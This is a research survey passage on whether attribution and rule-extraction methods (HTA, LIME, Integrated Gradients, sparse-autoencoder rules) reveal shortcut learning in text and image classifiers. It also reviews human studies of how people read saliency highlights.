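$$s_i = \sum_{h} A_{h,i} \cdot \mathrm{LD}(x_{h,i} W_h)$$

Here $A_{h,i}$ is the attention from the last position to token $i$ in head $h$, $x_{h,i}$ is the token's vector at the head's input, and $W_h$ is the transformation the head applies to that vector. LD converts the result into a difference between the two labels' logits.

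Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to "Sandler" and 40% to "great". The transformed vector for "Sandler" shifts the difference by −3, and the one for "great" shifts it by +1. Multiplying each shift by its attention weight gives scores of −1.8 and +0.4, which add up to the head's total effect of −1.4.

In a test on 1,000 reviews, the head-based score HTA and LIME both separated planted names from random ones better than Integrated Gradients did. HTA and LIME ordered the names about equally well, but HTA left a wider gap between the two groups relative to the spread of the scores. The wider gap makes it easier to choose a cut-off, which matters when a developer doesn't know the shortcut in advance. HTA also needs only one run of the model per text, while LIME needs at least a thousand. The test scored only names, so it doesn't show how often a planted name would outrank every other word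 in a review.

The more important result is that switching the heads off reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than 1 point. This is good evidence that these heads carried the shortcut and that GPT-2 didn't need them for ordinary reviews. Most of the remaining loss came from the good actor's name in negative reviews, which still lowered accuracy by 11 points. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that other heads can sometimes take over from those that are switched off, so switching heads off may not fix more complicated shortcuts.

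Rare shortcuts are also harder to trace. As the planted names became less frequent in training, more components contributed to the effect. At low frequencies, the most important head no longer distinguished the planted name from a random one.

HTA still returns one score per token, which can be confusing for phrases in a left-to-right model. In a review ending "Rating: 4/10", HTA found the rating, giving "10" by far the highest score, whereas LIME and Integrated Gradients missed it and ranked "vampire" and "annoy" first. "10" scored high because its vector also contains information from the "4" before it, and the rating's meaning is clear only once the model reaches "10". A developer who sees "10" at the top of the list for a negative prediction would have to work out that it reflects the whole rating.

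The same thing could happen with any combination of tokens. If GPT-2 learned the ordered-pair shortcut, HTA might give the second token most of the credit, because only the second token's vector can contain information about both. Eshuijs and colleagues mention an extreme case where a model stores the meaning of a whole sentence in the vector of its full stop. HTA would then highlight the full stop.

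### Describing attention as rules

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) describe token combinations with explicit rules. They extract these rules from the weights of attention heads rather than mining them from a dataset.

They start with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large dictionary. Each feature ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as a Canadian city. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it strongly, which is subjective and can mislead them. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues instead explain each feature in a head's output by the features that the head receives. They describe three kinds of rule:

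- **Skip-gram rules**, such as "Vancouver … speaks → English". If "Vancouver" appears earlier and the current word is "speaks", "English" becomes more likely as the next word.
- **Absence rules**, such as "Montreal … speaks ↛ English". "Montreal" suppresses the prediction of "English", so that prediction depends partly on "Montreal" not being in the text.
- **Counting rules**, which depend on how often a word appears, or whether it appears more often than another.

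Absence rules arise because a head's attention weights add up to 1. One feature in GPT-2 activates at the end of web addresses, when "com" attends to an earlier "://". If "twitter" is also in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and contributes almost nothing to the feature. If "twitter" took half of the attention, the feature's activation would fall by about half. Token scores can't show this rule in a text without "twitter", because there is no token to highlight.

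A head could have hundreds of millions of possible rules. To narrow them down, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues take the 100 earlier-word features that most promote the output feature, and pair each with the 100 current-word features that attend to it most. They rank these 10,000 pairs by their weights or by a gradient. To compute the gradient, they attach a multiplier to each pair's attention score and measure how sensitive the output feature is to that multiplier. This form of gradient attribution scores pairs of features inside a head instead of tokens in the input.

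### How well the rules fit

They tested how well skip-gram rules predict whether a feature is active in a given text, using 100 features from every head in GPT-2 small. Precision is the share of predicted activations that were real, and recall is the share of real activations that the rules predicted. Both depended on the number of rules and how they were ranked. Ranking by gradient gave higher recall with fewer rules than ranking by weights, but lower precision. Around 100 rules per feature described most features well. The fit was worse in higher layers, which also needed more rules.

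The precision figures are probably too high. The inactive texts were random, so few of them would contain a rule's pattern, and even an overly broad rule would produce few false positives. The researchers also set precision to 1 whenever the rules predicted no activations.

Absence rules seem to be common. In more than a quarter of cases in the first layer, and in most cases across all layers, a rough search found a feature that could suppress the main skip-gram rule. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the suppressing feature. The researchers confirmed the effect in the first layer by adding suppressing words to texts. Each additional copy lowered the average activation. They found only a few examples of counting rules, including a feature that was more active when "games" appeared several times.

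These rules are still far from describing a whole transformer. A rule can name actual words in the first layer, where the inputs are individual tokens, but in later layers the inputs are features that earlier layers have combined, and the rules leave out the MLPs that do much of the combining. The rules also treat each head separately, while a 2025 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports significant evidence that models spread attention features across several heads and even several layers. The number of rules is also a problem, since 100 rules for each of 2,048 features in each of GPT-2's 144 heads would come to about 29 million.

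Newer work tries to make such descriptions shorter or more faithful. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) used a language model to write Python programs that predict which tokens a head attends to. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads of GPT-2, TinyLlama and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 16% on average in the best case. The programs describe only which tokens a head attends to, and a developer needs to know more than that about a shortcut. *Semantic Regexes* (2026) replaces free-text descriptions of features with a structured language for patterns, and *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) ties extracted rules to particular neurons.

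Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues studied GPT-2 as a general language model, so their rules predict a feature rather than a label such as "negative". To find a shortcut in a film-review classifier, a developer would also need to measure how much each feature favours a label, perhaps with the logit difference that HTA uses. A rule like "4 … 10 → negative" would then show the combination of tokens, whereas HTA shows only a high score for "10".

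## Whether these methods reveal a shortcut nobody suspected

Most of the tests described so far check whether a method finds a cue the researchers already know about. Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens they had planted, and McCoy and colleagues suspected word overlap before they wrote HANS. A developer with a new classifier usually doesn't know what the shortcut is, or whether there is one. Token scores are attractive partly because people can compute them without a hypothesis, so it matters whether people can also use them to find a shortcut they didn't suspect.

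### Hidden cues in images

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) directly tested whether explanation methods reveal unsuspected shortcuts, but only in image classifiers. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. The researchers added a cue to the training pictures of one class: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to pictures of other classes switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. In the normal networks they used for comparison, this happened less than 10% of the time.

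They tested three kinds of explanation. Four gradient methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, scored each pixel. TCAV measured how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example pictures. Influence functions ranked the training pictures by their effect on a prediction.

The gradient methods were evaluated by measuring how similar two maps of pixel scores look. Under the rule of thumb used, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and more than 0.75 high. The table shows results for the tag, where the "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

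| Comparison | Hands, gradient | Hands, Integrated Gradients | Dogs, gradient | Dogs, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network relying on the tag, tagged picture, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Normal network, tagged picture, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| The two networks against each other, untagged picture | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

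The first row shows that both methods can point to a visible cue in a picture. The second row shows false alarms, where the maps highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. On dog pictures, plain gradients highlighted the tag slightly more clearly in these networks than in networks that relied on it, so a developer who saw a bright tag on such a map would have learned almost nothing about the network.

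The third row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem. The numbers alone don't establish this, since 0.35 to 0.42 is low and the maps evidently differed between the two networks. But a developer normally has no clean network for comparison, and a map of an untagged picture can't highlight the tag.

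The blurred background was hard to find even when the picture contained it. No gradient method scored above 0.35 against the ideal map on any dataset. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes only when the researchers tested for those concepts by name, and it did not detect the blur. Influence functions placed more training pictures with the cue near the top of the ranking, but the developer had to start from a picture that contained the cue.

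Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Network relying on a cue, no warning | Network relying on a cue, warning |
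|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the explanations made people a little more cautious, but no group clearly rejected the faulty network. Even with a warning, only the TCAV group clearly rejected it. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), users judged a network mainly by its predictions even when they also saw attributions, but good predictions on ordinary data don't rule out a shortcut.

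### How far this applies to text

A planted word is like the hospital tag, because it appears at a specific place in the input that a method can highlight. Length, formatting and overlap are more like the blur, because no single token contains them. Token scores should do badly on these shortcuts whether or not the developer suspects them.

Rare cues cause the same difficulty in text as in images. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from SST and fine-tuned BERT on the rest. On test reviews containing "movie", the model's accuracy fell to 47.5%, close to chance. Integrated Gradients made the problem easy to see in some of those reviews, but fewer than 3.3% of the texts contained the word. A developer who read 20 random texts would have at most an even chance of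 seeing the word at least once, and would need to read about 90 to be 95% sure of seeing it.

Idahl and colleagues therefore criticise studies that show people only texts containing the cue. The study in which nine graduate students looked for planted cues has a similar weakness. Pezeshkpour and colleagues told the students that the cues were specific words and showed them misclassified reviews from a test set seeded with those words. The students might have found fewer cues if they had not known what kind to look for.

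One advantage of text is that developers can easily score a whole corpus and read a summary. Ebert and colleagues found the rare comments beginning "redirect talk:" this way. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had similar success combining token scores from the tweets that their hate speech classifier had mislabelled. Apart from words on a list of hate speech terms, the top tokens included the full stop, the colon, "@" and "the". Masking one of the top tokens changed between 7% and 14% of predictions, compared with 1.8% for a random token. Some of this difference may arise because a tweet can contain several full stops, but the result suggests that the classifier responded to punctuation.

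According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), audits based on explanations have repeatedly uncovered failures that weren't obvious in otherwise accurate models, so people do sometimes find unsuspected shortcuts this way. But we can't tell from these successes how many shortcuts the same audits missed.

The finding about false alarms is harder to apply to text. Bastings and colleagues reported precision for models that had learned to use the planted tokens. A made-up token like "zeroa" might also score high in a model that ignores it, because it is unfamiliar. A developer could easily test this by inserting the same tokens into texts given to a model trained on the original data.

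### Scores when there is nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, studied token scores in models that had no real cue to learn. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, on meaningless 20-token sequences with random labels. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another contained only full stops and commas, and a third contained different punctuation marks in random order. They trained each model ten times from different random starting points and recorded the highest-scoring token in every test text.

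Neither a token's position nor its identity was related to the label, so the top tokens should have been spread about evenly across positions and kinds of token. Kamp and colleagues measured the distance from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for position, with the three datasets in the order above.

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39 / 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.24 / 0.66 / 0.05 |
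| Gradient times input | 0.18 / 0.37 / 0.30 | 0.11 / 0.36 / 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients, not multiplied by the input | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.23 | 0.07 / 0.16 / 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.15 / 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.12 / 0.07 / 0.03 |

Plain gradients had the strongest preference in every column except the last. In ModernBERT's worst case (0.66), they strongly favoured the start of the text. Preferences for particular tokens were usually weaker, though on average stronger in ModernBERT than in BERT. For example, Integrated Gradients favoured full stops over commas in ModernBERT.

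Kamp and colleagues attribute these preferences to the methods, and the methods' disagreement about the same models supports this view. But some of the preferences could be faithful, because a network trained on random labels may still respond strongly to the first token. Its chance-level accuracy shows only that this response didn't help it predict the label. Bastings and colleagues also showed that the way a method turns a gradient vector into one number strongly affects its results, so the findings for plain gradients may not apply to Grad-L2.

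The preferences seem weaker when a model has learned something real. In a second experiment, the models detected whether a text described causes and effects, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each text contained three sentences, all causal or all non-causal, and the researchers used every possible order, so the top token should have fallen in each sentence position a third of the time. For BERT, it fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. For ModernBERT, the distance from an even spread in non-causal texts was only 0.01 to 0.03. However, the top token was more often punctuation or a word like "the" in non-causal texts, perhaps because they contained no causal word to highlight.

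These preferences matter most to a developer without a hypothesis. Someone checking whether "Spielberg" affects a classifier can ignore the full stops, but someone looking for anything unusual may mistake them for a shortcut. Averaging over a corpus wouldn't remove these preferences, because they are systematic. A method that favours the start of a text could rank "redirect talk:" highly even if the classifier ignored it. One possible control is to train a copy of the classifier on shuffled labels and treat words that rank highly in both versions as possible artefacts of the method. Masking the suspected token, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues did, is a more direct check.

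Comparing several methods is a less reliable control. Kamp and colleagues found that the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position preference in all six combinations of model and dataset. This is partly arithmetic, because when most methods favor all positions about equally, the one with the strongest preference will also differ most from the rest. And in Bastings and colleagues' tests of two-token shortcuts in BERT, the outlier, Grad-L2, performed best.

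### People reading highlights

Readers can misinterpret the scores even when the scores are right. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) coloured the words of 150 sentences at random, showed them to 50 crowd workers, and asked how important a given word was to the model. Only the colour should have affected the answers, but people also rated short words as less important than long ones. Readers could therefore underrate the importance of ratings like "3 / 10", which consist entirely of short tokens. Showing the scores as bar charts instead of colours removed the effect of word length.

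For *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran similar experiments with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. When the colours were random, a strongly coloured word could make the next word in the same phrase seem more important, as "New" might do for "York". Strongly coloured neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect. The pattern changed when the colours came from estimated Shapley values, but neighbours still affected the ratings.

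People seem to read highlights partly as phrases. But Jacovi and colleagues asked about one word at a time and did not ask whether the model had used two words together. There seems to be no study of whether readers can tell from highlights that two words matter only in combination, let alone that their order matters.

The study closest to a search for unknown cues in text is *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, in which Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People get this right only about 60% of the time, so participants had few expectations about which words mattered. They practised editing reviews to lower BERT's confidence, with or without highlights, and then edited new reviews without any help. The table shows how far they lowered BERT's confidence on the new reviews.

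| Help during practice | Average reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2 |
| LIME highlights | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients highlights | 10.4 |
| Highlights from a simple word-based model | 14.9 |
| The same highlights and a list of 40 words | 23.6 |

Neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients made a significant difference. Integrated Gradients helped only during practice, while the highlights were visible. The list of words helped most. It came from a linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT on another 13,700 reviews. This suggests that people learn more from a summary of the classifier's behaviour than from highlights on individual texts. But the linear model adds up the effects of single words, so its list can't reveal combinations of words.

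None of these explanations helped participants guess BERT's predictions. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, likewise found that explanations had no significant effect on how accurately people judged comments. Judging comments is a different task from finding a shortcut, but both studies suggest that highlights are less informative to readers than they look.

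### What each approach needs in advance

The developer has to provide something before any of these approaches can find a shortcut. In the table, "outputs" means the developer only has to run the classifier, while "weights" means the developer needs access to the network itself.

| Approach | Access to the classifier | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets such as HANS | Outputs | A suspected shortcut |
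| Grad-L2 on individual texts | Weights | Texts that contain the cue |
| Wang and colleagues' word lists | Weights | A second dataset without the same shortcut |
| Ebert and colleagues' groups of texts | Weights | A large sample of texts and a number of groups |
| Integrated Hessians | Weights | Texts that contain the cue, and a baseline |
| CafGa | Outputs | A grouping of the words |
| SPEX and ProxySPEX | Outputs | Texts that contain the cue, and a choice of units to hide |
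| Friedman, Wettig and Chen's grammar | None to find rules, outputs to test them | Labelled training data with fairly short texts |
| Ravuru and Srivastava's rules | Outputs | A language for rules, and a language model to suggest them |
| Influence functions | Weights | The training data, and a prediction that the shortcut affected |
| Head-based token attribution | Weights | Texts that contain the cue, and the labels to compare |

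A developer who suspects nothing in particular should probably start with an approach that searches a whole dataset, because the other approaches depend on choosing the right text. Dataset searches still limit what the developer can find. Even a grammar, which can represent phrases and word order, can't compare the lengths of two sentences.

Rules written as code have the fewest restrictions of this kind, but a language model has to propose them first. Ravuru and Srivastava present the overlap and negation rules they found in MNLI as an independent rediscovery of known biases. But GPT-4o's training data probably included descriptions of those biases, so the result doesn't show that it would find an unfamiliar shortcut. To test that, researchers could plant a multi-token shortcut in a new dataset, train a classifier on it, and give the classifier to developers without telling them what kind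 of cue to look for, or whether there is one.
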